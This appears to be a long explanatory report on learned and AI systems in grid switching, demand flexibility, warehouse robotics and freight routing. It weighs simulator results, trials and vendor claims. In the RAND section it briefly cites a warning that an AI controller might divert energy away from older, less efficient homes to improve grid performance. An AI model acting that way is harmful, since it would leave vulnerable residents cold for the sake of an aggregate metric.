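The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 points that arrives 50 steps later counts as about 60 points now. If γ is too low, the program may relieve one line in a way that causes a worse problem an hour later.

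As with forecast errors, a good average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an action gains 1 point each time but causes a collapse, with a penalty of 100 points, once in 1,000 uses. The penalty averages only 0.1 points per use, so training favours the action. A controller that used it 100 times a day would cause a collapse about every ten days. Designers can increase the penalty, but Malik points out that this doesn't guarantee safety, especially in conditions the program did not encounter in training. One response is to add an action filter.

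### Grid2Op and the RTE competitions

Programs are trained in a simulator because learning by trial and error on a real grid could cause blackouts. Grid2Op, developed by engineers at the French transmission operator RTE, is a widely used simulator. It loads a scenario with changing demand and generation, applies the program's action, calculates the resulting power flows and returns the new state and reward. If overloads lead to a collapse, the run ends early. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's neural network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. Malik uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the program's behaviour can change in a single update.

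RTE used this approach in a series of public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which began in 2019 with a small grid of 14 substations. Entrants submitted programs that had to keep a simulated grid running through scenarios they had not seen. In 2020, one track added an opponent that disconnected lines. In 2021, RTE asked for programs that would raise an alarm when they predicted they would fail, so that a human operator could take over.

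The competitions gave researchers a common test and showed that learned programs could manage simulated congestion. According to Malik, these programs can do well under normal conditions but often fail after rare disturbances or on a grid with a different layout. A winning score also depends on the organisers' scenarios and rules, which differ from the conditions RTE's human operators work under.

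### Results under stress and on an unfamiliar grid

Malik's own experiments test both weaknesses. He trained programs on a 14-bus grid (a bus is a connection point in a grid model) and limited each run to 200 steps. At five minutes a step, a common setting in Grid2Op, 200 steps represent less than 17 hours.

Under normal conditions, a plain reinforcement-learning program kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps. When Malik forced a line out of service, the average fell to 50 steps, and the highest line loading averaged 21 percent above the limit. The N-1 rule requires every real grid to survive such a loss. A two-level version with an action filter kept the grid running for all 200 steps in the same test.

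The results on an unfamiliar grid are harder to interpret. Malik moved programs from the small grid to a larger one from the 2021 competition without retraining them. The version with the filter and the plain program both survived all 200 steps, with highest loadings of 0.87 and 0.88 respectively, so the test was evidently too easy to show an advantage in survival. Malik presents the filtered version's survival as evidence that its design transfers to new grids, but he reports forced line losses only for the small grid and does not compare his programs with one that does nothing.

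Other details weaken the evidence. The main text lists reconnection, generator changes and substation rearrangement among the actions, but according to the appendix, the programs could only disconnect one line or do nothing. Malik gives the larger grid 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another, but connecting 118 buses would take at least 117 lines. He also does not make clear how a network built to score the small grid's actions could score the larger set. The paper has a single author and still contains drafting instructions about replacing its charts. Its clearest finding, the fall from 164 steps to 50, comes from one simulated grid and a few runs.

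### From the simulator to a real grid

Even flawless simulator results would leave much unknown about a controller's reliability. The first reason is that serious failures are rare, so a short test may contain none. Malik's best controller survived 20 runs with forced line losses, but a controller that failed in 14 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Those runs would also have to include severe events, such as an ice storm that brings down several lines, because tests on mild days reveal little about how a controller would handle them.

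A second problem is that the simulator itself can be wrong. If it predicts that a switching action will load a neighbouring line to 97 percent of its limit, and the real flow is 5 percent higher, the line reaches 102 percent and is overloaded. Malik's programs received complete information about the simulated grid, but a control room has missing and faulty measurements, so its software has to estimate the state of the grid. A learned program could therefore choose an action that suits the estimated grid but is a bad choice for the actual one.

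Grid2Op also calculates steady flows at each five-minute step, but not how frequency and voltage change between steps. On a real grid, a circuit breaker may fail to open, or a switching action may disturb a generator within a second. The program could receive a full reward for an action that looks safe at the end of a step but would have caused trouble in the first few seconds.

The third difficulty is that a grid's layout keeps changing. The region that the California ISO oversees has about 3,000 generation and transmission outages active at once, so a controller there would rarely work with the grid exactly as designed. New lines and power plants change the layout further. A program may have learned that opening a certain line reduces the load on a neighbouring one, but the same action could overload the neighbouring line when another line is out for repairs. Retraining after every change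 would take time and require new tests, and the control room would still need a way to operate in the meantime.

These problems do not rule out learned switching. A program could first make suggestions that staff compare with their own decisions, and a solver could check each suggestion against the current state of the grid. Such a trial would reveal errors that the simulator missed, although it might run for years before a severe emergency occurred.

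### Who operates the switches today

Automatic switching is already common, but most of it does not use machine learning. On high-voltage grids, protective relays open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when current and voltage readings indicate a fault. Engineers choose the relays' settings.

Some local distribution grids have a more elaborate system, called fault location, isolation and service restoration. If a tree falls on a line, sensors show which section has the fault. The system opens the switches on both sides of that section, then closes another switch so that customers beyond the fault get power by a different route. The system usually follows rules and a network model that engineers wrote.

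Even this conventional automation is far from universal in North America. T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* reports a 2026 survey of 141 utility and energy professionals in the United States and Canada, in which only 12 percent of utilities had fully deployed advanced systems of this type. Capital cost was the biggest barrier to wider use, according to 52 percent of respondents. The research firm Zpryme ran the survey for S&C Electric, which makes grid equipment and has an interest in the subject. The 12 percent figure covers conventional automation on local grids and does not measure the use of AI, but it shows how slowly utilities can adopt automatic switching even when the method is established.

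There is no publicly known case of a learned system choosing and carrying out switching actions on a high-voltage grid without a person's approval. A private trial could exist, since operators do not publish everything they test, but public accounts consistently describe a smaller role for AI. The California ISO gives its staff the final decision, and ERCOT describes machine learning as a source of recommendations to its operators. *Market Insight*, from the consultancy Verdantix, finds that utilities are adopting AI faster for forecasting and planning than for autonomous real-time control, where security, regulatory and operational risks slow adoption.

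*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which has a co-author at RTE, draws on a survey of 110 experts about where machine learning could improve grid tools. It concludes that system operators need to change how they organise research and development to make faster progress while keeping high standards of testing and safety. The survey covers possible improvements, so it doesn't measure how many control rooms use such tools.

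Utilities do not yet share a standard way to decide when an AI tool is ready. EPRI has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to create one. Its more than 25 founding members include utilities, system operators and NERC. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes plans for a list of failure modes, templates for recording evidence and an open-source assessment kit. A common method would let a utility compare suppliers' claims, such as EPRI's own claim about hallucinations.

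An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Such records matter even when a person makes the final decision. If an operator accepts an AI assistant's suggestion to open a line and another line then overloads, investigators need to know which measurements and procedures the assistant had retrieved, which version of the model was running and what the operator saw on the screen. Without those records, they may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the operator's judgement.

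## Automatic control of buildings, batteries and car chargers

Control-room staff still approve the switching of high-voltage lines, but nobody approves each action when software turns down an office's heating or delays a car's charging. These devices provide flexible demand, meaning electricity use that people or software can shift in time or reduce on request. A wrong decision about one device hardly affects the grid, but the same decision in 200,000 homes at once can be as serious as the loss of a large power station.

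### How software schedules a device

The software predicts what a device's owner will need, receives a price or a request from the grid, and works out a schedule within limits that the owner has set. For a heated building, the main prediction is the indoor temperature, which a simple model can estimate:

T′ = T + h × (Q − k × (T − U)) / C

T is the indoor temperature now, T′ is the indoor temperature h hours later, and U is the outdoor temperature. Q is the heat from the heating system in kilowatts. The building loses k kilowatts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and warming it by one degree takes C kilowatt-hours.

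When it is 0°C outside and 20°C inside, an invented house with a k of 0.2 and a C of 5 loses 4 kilowatts of heat, so with the heating off it cools by about 0.8 degrees in an hour. If the residents accept anything from 19 to 21 degrees, the software can warm the house to 21 before the evening peak and then leave the heating off for about two and a half hours.

Software can fit k and C to past thermostat readings, so this part is a learned system, though a very simple one. An optimiser then looks for the cheapest schedule. The prediction will be wrong if someone leaves a window open, so an ordinary thermostat should still turn the heating on if the room cools to 19 degrees, whatever the schedule.

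Software that controls a car charger has to predict when the driver will leave and how much energy the battery will need. Suppose a car arrives home at 6 p.m. and needs 21 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. A 7-kilowatt (kW) charger can supply that in three hours, so the software can pick the three cheapest of the 13 hours available. A driver who leaves unexpectedly at 3 a.m. may find the battery half full, so such schemes usually include an override.

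The Australian energy company AGL (2023) found in a trial that customers would accept remote control of their car chargers if they could opt out, and that they rarely opted out. Remote control reduced charging during the evening peak. But there was less evening charging to reduce than AGL had expected, because customers whose electricity was cheaper at night had already moved much of their charging to those hours with timers, which require no prediction.

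### Virtual power plants

A single home battery is too small for a system operator to deal with. A virtual power plant pools many such devices and offers them to the grid as one resource. The company that runs it, called an aggregator, estimates how much power its devices can supply or save, sells that amount, and sends each device a command when the grid needs the power.

On 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries in California discharged from 7 to 9 p.m. in a test to prepare for heatwaves in August and September, according to pv magazine USA's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025). The consultancy Brattle first put the average output at 535 MW and later at 539 MW, or about 5 kW per battery. Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test* reports that output stayed flat for the two hours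 and visibly reduced the state's net load. The reduction was about 1.9 percent of peak net load.

Tesla and Sunrun, the two largest aggregators in the test, commissioned Brattle's analysis, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla, Sunrun hail ‘win-win for the household and the grid’*. The fall in net load is fairly easy to confirm from grid data, but Brattle's estimate of the savings is more open to question because it depends on what gas plants would otherwise have charged. pv magazine USA's *California's home batteries are replacing gas plants and saving hundreds of millions* (2025) puts the estimate at $178 million in payments to homeowners, instead of $220 million to $399 million for gas plants.

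The test was also planned for a fixed hour. Discharging full batteries at 7 p.m. requires reliable communications but little forecasting, so the result is better evidence that the hardware and commands work than that any learned system does. Tesla's batteries supplied 459 MW, about 85 percent of the total, so a faulty update to them could have removed most of the plant's output.

Britain is opening its grid to similar pools. Its system operator, NESO, has relaxed the metering rules for small devices so that aggregators can offer car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries in the market it uses to balance supply and demand. A car can help only while it is plugged in, and a trial called CrowdFlex tested whether payments would persuade drivers to plug in more often. Some received up to £3 a week, depending on how often they plugged in, and others received a flat £8 a month. By the end, NESO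 had data from 375 events and more than 13,000 customers of two companies, Ohme and OVO.

### RAND's model of a cold week

Trials like these involve a small part of a grid's demand. To estimate what wider use might achieve, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran simulations for *The use of AI for improving energy security* (2024). They used PyPSA, a modelling program that can calculate the cheapest way for a grid to meet demand.

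The team modelled one very cold week in Europe, where it found the best data, and compared three uses of AI. The first, load reduction, adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to reduce their energy use. The second, load shifting, moves consumption to cheaper hours, for example by running a washing machine later in the evening. The third controls wind farm turbines.

According to RAND, load reduction more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Load shifting hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Turbine control saved almost nothing.

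Load reduction probably did best because it lowers the total energy that power plants have to supply. Shifting load leaves the total the same, and in a very cold week the other hours may be nearly as expensive. The finding of no benefit for wind farms is less certain, since van Soest and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of their method may explain it. They also found that combining applications did not necessarily improve energy security in every respect, so the separate gains can't simply be added up.

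The 10 percent applies to a week of extreme strain, and the figure for an ordinary week could be quite different. This kind of model can calculate what a given fall in demand is worth to the grid, but it can't test whether the software would achieve that fall in real, occupied buildings. RAND also warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. Setting a minimum temperature for every home would prevent the worst of this but would lose some of the savings.

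### Why grids need people to act at different times

Grids could not supply every customer's appliances at full power at once. They don't have to, because people boil kettles, shower and plug in cars at different times, which engineers call diversity. *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging “REV”* (2022), commissioned by National Grid ESO, estimates that about one electric car in eight would be charging at the busiest time of a weekday evening if nobody managed the charging.

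Suppose 10,000 drivers each have a 7 kW charger and decide independently when to use it, with a one-in-eight chance of charging at a given moment. On average, 1,250 cars are charging, and that number usually varies by only about 33 (one standard deviation), so the grid operator can plan for roughly 9 MW with some confidence. This calculation only works if the drivers' decisions are independent. If one controller starts all 10,000 chargers at once, demand is 70 MW.

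Chargers that start at the same time can severely affect a whole grid. If 200,000 chargers of 7 kW each start at once, they add 1,400 MW (1.4 GW) of demand. On a 50-hertz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency would initially fall at 1.4 × 50 / (2 × 150), or about 0.23 hertz per second. If no other equipment responded, it would fall by half a hertz in a little over two seconds.

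That matches the largest sudden loss that the British grid currently has to withstand, which NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* gives as 1,400 MW. The grid should therefore survive the 200,000 chargers, but its fast reserves would already be in use, and a power station that failed in the same minute could cause a blackout. NESO's minimum for stored energy is 120 gigawatt-seconds, lower than in the example, so the frequency would initially fall by about 0.29 hertz per second. A proposal to reduce the minimum to 102 gigawatt-seconds would increase that rate to 0.34 hertz per second.

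Many chargers can switch at the same moment even if none is faulty and the software controlling them isn't intelligent. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), an earlier report for National Grid ESO, lists many possible triggers, including a cheap rate that begins on the hour, an aggregator's command, a timed software update and a programming error. Most smart chargers set their clocks over the internet, so the clocks agree to within about a second. Sygensys develops technology for managing demand, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

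Devices can also act together without communicating, even when no machine learning is involved. German rules written by engineers once required solar installations to shut down as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible when only a few rooftops had panels, but once the installations produced several gigawatts, one brief rise in frequency could have shut down more generation than all of Europe's fast reserves could replace.

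Learned controllers could cause the same problem in a less obvious way. A cheap rate at 00:30 is public, so a system operator can prepare for it. If many chargers use the same model to predict the cheapest hour, a revised weather forecast could shift their charging schedules simultaneously, at a time that nobody outside the aggregator expected.

### Evidence from car charging at night

Cheap night rates have already synchronised some chargers. Octopus Go, a British tariff, started its low price at 00:30. Sygensys plotted the national grid's frequency on the night of 2 December 2021 and found abrupt changes at midnight and 00:30. Sygensys cautions that this correlation does not prove the tariff was the cause, and describes the effect of such loads at the time as small enough for the grid operator to manage.

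Household meters give more direct evidence. In groups of homes that all have electric cars, overnight demand peaks at about four times its early evening level, according to Rowland's article *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, published by the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult. The data show a spike at 00:30 and a sharp drop at 05:30, when the discount ends.

Few streets consist entirely of homes with electric cars, so it is more useful to ask how many such homes it takes to cause problems. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) recorded charging in 96 real homes, where an aggregator had scheduled it to suit each household's tariff. They then used the records to simulate two local networks, with 120 and 205 homes, and varied the share of homes with electric cars from 10 to 80 percent.

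A new peak appeared at about 1 a.m. Once more than 30 percent of homes had electric cars, it was higher than the traditional evening peak. In the most extreme cases it was between 2.4 and 4 times as high, depending on the network. The cars' distance from the local transformer made almost no difference, because the problem was timing.

Samende and colleagues used data from real charging but simulated the overloads. They found the same 30 percent threshold in every network they modelled and suggest that the problem could be universal. That goes beyond their evidence, because every simulation drew on the same 96 homes and gave the homes without electric cars the same demand. A town with a lot of electric heating would have a higher evening peak and probably a different threshold.

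Coordination probably explains why the trial seems to contradict RAND's finding that load shifting smooths demand. A program like PyPSA normally plans for the whole grid at once, so it tends to move demand to hours with spare capacity. The chargers in the trial followed tariffs that did not account for the local network or what other chargers were doing.

NESO reports that it is seeing more sudden steps in power flows, and that the risk grows when fleets of batteries or chargers change state at the same time. It cites a government projection that Britain's flexible demand will grow from 2.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 10 to 12 gigawatts in 2030, much of which the control room will not be able to see. More homes will also be able to respond to prices. The UK government's *Clean flexibility roadmap 2026 update* (2026) reports that by mid-June more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to billing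 arrangements based on half-hourly use.

### The rebound after a shared pause

Switching many devices off at the same time can cause a peak in demand later. In an invented example, 100,000 homes have heat pumps that each draw 3 kW when running and run half the time on a cold day. About 50,000 are on at any moment, drawing 150 MW in total. At 6 p.m. an aggregator pauses them all for an hour, which cuts demand by 150 MW.

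By 7 p.m., nearly every home is cooler than its thermostat setting, so almost all the heat pumps start when the pause ends. Demand jumps to 300 MW, twice the normal level, and stays high for about an hour while the homes warm up. If the evening peak lasts until 8 p.m., the pause has made the second half of the peak worse. The heat pumps may also keep switching on and off together for some time, until differences between the houses stagger their cycles again.

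An aggregator can reduce the rebound by restarting homes in groups, but this is harder to arrange after a power cut. National Grid ESO expects the surge after a blackout to become larger and last longer as electric cars and heat pumps spread. After an outage of several days, far more than one in eight electric cars would need charging.

### Random start times and their limits

A simple remedy is to make each device wait a random time before it acts. British regulations from 2021 set a default random delay of up to ten minutes for chargers. With that delay, the 200,000 chargers would add about 140 MW a minute instead of 1,400 MW at once, which gives power stations time to respond.

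Ten minutes may not be enough for a much larger fleet. Sygensys considers a case where 20,000 MW of charging moves to the start of a cheap period and demand climbs by 2,000 MW a minute. It compares this with an occasion when flows on three undersea power cables changed by up to 275 MW a minute, which pushed the grid's frequency slightly outside its operating limits.

A short delay also does little to reduce the load on a local transformer, because charging takes hours and the cars still overlap. Suppose the 200,000 cars each need two hours of charging within a six-hour cheap period. If start times were spread randomly over the first four hours, up to half the cars would be charging at once, and demand would peak at 700 MW. A controller that spread the charging evenly over all six hours could keep the peak to about 470 MW.

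Random scheduling is less reliable at preventing overloads on a single street. If ten cars are each scheduled at random in the same way, there is about a 5 percent probability at any moment in the middle of the night that eight or more are charging, which would overload a transformer that can supply only seven.

The British delay has gaps as well. Drivers can override it, and it doesn't cover charging controlled by the car's own timer. Under the rules as Sygensys described them in 2022, chargers could also start immediately if they lost their connection. That fallback helps a driver who needs a full battery in the morning, but if an aggregator's servers fail, thousands of chargers may start at once and cause the surge the delay was meant to prevent. Chargers that kept to their last schedule during short interruptions would avoid this surge.

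Samende and colleagues propose that the local network operator give each aggregator a limit based on past demand and current conditions, and pay it to keep its total between 40 and 70 percent of that limit. This would give the aggregator a reason to spread charging across the night instead of charging every car in the cheapest hour. The scheme depends on live measurements from local networks, and the researchers leave real-time operation to future work.

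## Routing freight and running warehouses

Unlike a car-charging schedule, which only sets when each car draws power, a freight schedule must also specify where goods wait, which vehicle carries them and the order of its stops. Machine-learning models supply predictions for many of these decisions, and conventional optimisers often use the predictions to produce a plan, as they do with electricity forecasts.

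### From a sales forecast to a stock level

Retailers must order goods before they know how many they will sell. Sales forecasts use the same kinds of input as electricity forecasts, plus prices and promotions. A grid operator can forecast the combined demand of millions of people, but a supermarket needs a separate forecast for each product in each shop, and a shop may sell six jars of a sauce one week and none the next.

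The right order also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a shop loses u in profit on every item that a customer wanted but couldn't buy, and o on every item it has to throw away. The best order is the quantity that demand will stay within with probability p, where:

p = u / (u + o)

For example, if a grocer makes $3 on each tray of strawberries it sells and loses $1 on each tray it throws away, then p is 0.75, and the grocer should order enough to meet demand on three days out of four. Working out that amount requires a probabilistic forecast, which forecasters can score with the same pinball loss they use for electricity.

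The retailer must also decide where to keep its stock. Suppose four regions each buy an average of 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation of 20, and each regional warehouse holds two standard deviations of spare stock. Together they hold 160 spare units. A single central warehouse would need only 80, because high sales in one region often coincide with low sales in another. However, its goods would have to travel further. The saving also depends on sales varying independently between regions, and a heatwave, for example, may raise sales of electric fans in all four at once.

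### The bullwhip effect

Forecasting errors can grow as orders pass from shops to wholesalers and on to factories. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) defines the bullwhip effect as the increase in demand variability as information moves up this chain.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop sells 100 cases a week and restocks every weekend to three times that week's sales, or 300 cases. One week it sells 110. It has 190 cases left and now wants 330, so it orders 140. Its wholesaler follows the same rule. After sending out 140 cases, the wholesaler has 160 left and wants 420, so it orders 260 from the factory. The next week, the shop sells 110 again and orders 110. The wholesaler now wants 330 cases and has 310, so it orders 20.

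Customers bought 10 percent more, but orders to the factory went from 100 to 260 and then to 20. The shop and the wholesaler each followed a reasonable rule, but the wholesaler treated the shop's restocking as lasting demand. Delays make the swings worse, because a firm still waiting for a delivery may order the same goods again.

### Language models in the Beer Game

Companies could let language models make such ordering decisions. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. In the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill. Shipments typically take two weeks to arrive, the players can't talk to each other, and only the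 retailer sees what customers buy.

The researchers gave each role to a language model and compared the total cost with results from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Older models did worse than the students. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, without any special preparation, had total costs 33 percent lower than the student teams, and teams of Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had costs 77 percent lower. With a spending limit and shared sales data, the largest saving was 80 percent.

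Averages hid a lot of variation, however. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that student teams' costs averaged between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst game therefore cost more than the average student game, even though its own average was much lower.

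Long and colleagues call the growth of this variation "agent bullwhip". In repeated games with identical customer demand, the retailer's orders hardly differed from game to game, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed widely, and the differences grew over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought four units every week, so the models must have created the instability. Asking the model for each decision 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. The researchers blame systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring goods already on the way.

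A spending limit, which works like an action filter, stopped the models from placing panic orders. It cut costs by 41 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, and only 3 percent for Qwen. Showing every player the current customer demand also helped all the models. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it helped an older model a lot, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone.

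Further training by reinforcement learning in simulated games improved reliability the most. The training program scored each decision by comparing the costs that followed it with the same player's costs from the same week in other games. The trained model produced much steadier orders, but it had learned from all four players' experience. When the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's costs alone, extreme orders persisted. Real supply chains usually consist of separate companies that may not want to share their costs.

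These learned systems therefore reduced costs compared with students but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect, and they added a source of variation that a fixed ordering formula lacks. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that teams of identical language models amplified orders along the chain, though with much lower variance than human players in earlier studies.

Both results come from a game that many management courses teach, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. A real company buys thousands of products from suppliers that sometimes fail to deliver. The models Long and colleagues tested are also no longer among the most capable, and newer ones may order more steadily.

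### Robot traffic in Amazon's warehouses

In many Amazon warehouses, robots drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to workers who pick out the items. Hundreds of robots may share one floor, so they can block each other in the aisles.

Amazon developed a set of learned models called DeepFleet to forecast this traffic. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, compares four designs. The design that did best on most measures predicts each robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting, from its recent history and the 30 nearest robots. A conventional program then moves the simulated robots one by one, and any robot whose next space is taken waits. Repeating these steps produces a forecast of the whole floor.

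The researchers tested 60-second forecasts on a week of data from seven floors that the models had not seen in training. They measured congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

congestion delay = (actual time − time with no interference) / actual time

If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20 percent of the trip. The best design's forecast of this share was off by 3.4 percent of its value, so in this example it would predict about 19.3 or 20.7 percent. Its forecasts of the robots' paths were off by an average of almost 9 metres, so it was better at predicting how much congestion would occur than where each robot would be. A design nine times larger, which treated the floor as an image, had an error of 187 percent in its congestion forecast.

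Accurate forecasts are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Amazon claims that DeepFleet will cut robots' travel time by 10 percent across a fleet of one million robots at more than 300 sites, but gives no method or baseline for the figure. *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (Durham, August 2025) said that the system could already assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, with a 10 percent gain in efficiency, although Amazon still had "a lot to figure out". The research paper from the same month presents these uses as goals, and it measures how well the models forecast rather than whether they reduce travel time.

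The claimed gain would be large if it came only from avoiding congestion. In the example above, DeepFleet would have to eliminate half the waiting to cut the trip from 100 seconds to 90. It could also save time by giving each task to a closer robot, but Amazon does not say how much each method contributes.

### Matching trucks to loads

Giving each load to the nearest truck can waste fuel. In a hypothetical example, truck A is 10 miles from the first load and 20 miles from the second, while truck B is 20 miles from the first and 80 miles from the second. If A takes the first load because it is nearer, B has to drive 80 miles to the second, and the trucks travel a total of 90 miles empty. If A takes the second load and B takes the first, they travel 40 miles empty.

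An optimiser can easily find the better match, even with thousands of trucks. The harder part is knowing when each truck will be free, how long loading will take and whether a haulier will accept the price. A learned system can estimate these from past jobs. If it predicts that truck B will be free at noon but the truck is still at a loading dock at three, the dispatcher has to find another truck or tell the customer that the load will be late.

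### The vehicle routing problem

A delivery van's route is harder to plan because it has many stops. The vehicle routing problem is to find the cheapest set of routes that serves every customer. In its basic form, the optimiser minimises:

Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if a van drives directly from i to j and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every pair of stops, including the depot, where each route starts and ends. Each customer must get exactly one visit, and no van may carry more than its capacity.

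Many customers also have a time window, such as 9 to 11 a.m. If a van goes from stop i to stop j, its arrival times must satisfy:

tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + sᵢ + dᵢⱼ

tᵢ and tⱼ are the arrival times, sᵢ is the time the driver spends at stop i, and dᵢⱼ is the driving time. Each arrival must also fall within the customer's window, although a van that is early can wait.

A van can visit ten stops in about 3.6 million orders. For 120 stops, the number of orders has 199 digits, so no computer can check them all. Most routing programs therefore use a metaheuristic, a set of search rules that finds good routes without proving that they are the best. The program might start with a workable route, swap two stops or move one to another van, and keep the change if it lowers the cost. It sometimes accepts a worse route, which can help it find a better one later.

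The easiest way to use machine learning in route planning is to predict travel and stop times. Engineers can fit a model to past journeys to estimate how long a road will take to drive at 8 a.m. on a wet Monday, or how long a driver will need at a block of flats. The optimiser then uses these predictions as fixed inputs, even though sending many drivers along the same route at once may slow it down.

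A learned system can also imitate experienced drivers. If drivers regularly leave one street until the afternoon because lorries block it in the morning, a model trained on their routes can learn to do the same without anyone recording the reason. But it may copy detours that no longer serve a purpose, such as one around roadworks that finished last year.

Alternatively, a neural network can quickly produce a complete route, which an optimiser then repairs. If the network puts 130 parcels in a van that holds 120, the optimiser moves ten to a neighbouring van and rechecks the time windows. *DeepFleet* describes similar work on warehouse robots from 2024 onwards, in which learned predictions guided a conventional path search, making it faster and improving its results.

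### UPS's ORION

The best-known routing program is much older than these methods. The delivery company UPS began modernising its operations in 2003, tested prototypes of ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) from 2008 to 2011 and launched it in 2013. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes ORION as a metaheuristic optimiser. By then it was planning a daily route for each of the company's 55,000 US drivers.

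ORION sometimes gives advice that a driver might not expect. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a case in which it was cheaper for the driver to return to an area later in the day than to make extra stops there straight away. Those stops could have delayed more urgent deliveries. But drivers also benefit from familiar routes, and UPS designed the program to keep them reasonably consistent from day to day.

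UPS expected the full system to cost $250 million. According to INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, it had saved more than $320 million by December 2015, and UPS expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it. Field Technologies Online's *UPS Wins 2016 INFORMS Franz Edelman Award* (2016) reports that the system was expected to cut driving by 100 million miles a year.

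These numbers are consistent with each other. Over 250 working days, 100 million miles is about seven miles per driver per day. Jack Levis, who led the work at UPS, told Transport Topics that saving one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year, so seven would be worth about $350 million. But all the figures come from UPS, so their agreement does not independently confirm the savings. They are also for an optimiser that engineers wrote, so they don't show how much a learned system would add.

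### How 15 seconds become 250 hours

Small errors in predicted times add up over a route. If a model allows 15 seconds too little for each of 120 stops, the driver finishes 30 minutes late. If 500 vans run late by the same amount, their delays total 250 hours in a day.

The damage is this large because every error is in the same direction. If the predictions were equally likely to be too high or too low, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 15 seconds at each stop, most of the errors would cancel out. The standard deviation for the whole route would be 15 × √120 seconds, or less than three minutes.

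A late van can also disrupt the next stage of transport. If vans are due back at the depot at 5 p.m. and a long-distance truck leaves at 5:15, the truck must either wait for a late van or leave without the parcels it collected. Customers whose time windows closed before the van arrived may need another delivery the next day, which makes that day's routes longer.

Levis valued one minute per driver per day at $14.6 million a year across UPS, or about $265 per driver. At that rate, a 30-minute daily error on each of 500 vans would cost about $4 million a year.

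Retraining on recent journeys should correct the error if the records are accurate. But drivers who fall behind may skip breaks or run between the van and the door. Their recorded times will then make the schedule look realistic, and the retrained model will keep setting the same pace.

### Driverless trucks

Learned systems have more control when they drive the vehicle. In the United States, Aurora Innovation runs trucks with nobody in the cab on fixed routes, such as the motorway between Dallas and Houston. By October 2026, its trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles without a driver, according to a company figure in the Financial Express article *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* Fixed routes reduce the risk of distribution shift because the company can test the software on the roads it will use. Unexpected events, such as a burst tyre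 or a crash ahead, can still happen on these routes.

Half a million miles is too short a distance to compare the risk of fatal crashes, because human truck drivers would probably have had none over the same distance.

Aurora plans to expand its fleet from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of 2026, according to Financial Express, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that in late October more than 20 additional trucks were built and almost ready to join the fleet, and that Aurora expected production to reach 20 a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add only 80 trucks, so the target leaves little room for delay.

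Aurora also expects 30,000 trucks to use its system by 2030. Its order book includes an agreement with Charger Logistics for up to 500 trucks, but *Aurora Innovation Aktie*, a December 2026 article for investors, describes the agreement as non-binding. Such forecasts deserve some caution because many self-driving truck projects failed in the early 2020s (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*).

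Aurora's rival Kodiak AI was further from starting driverless long-haul service. In September, it considered its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough, 93 percent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). By November, it put its readiness at 99 percent and planned to remove safety drivers starting in December. Both figures are Kodiak's own, and the last few percent may include the hardest problems.

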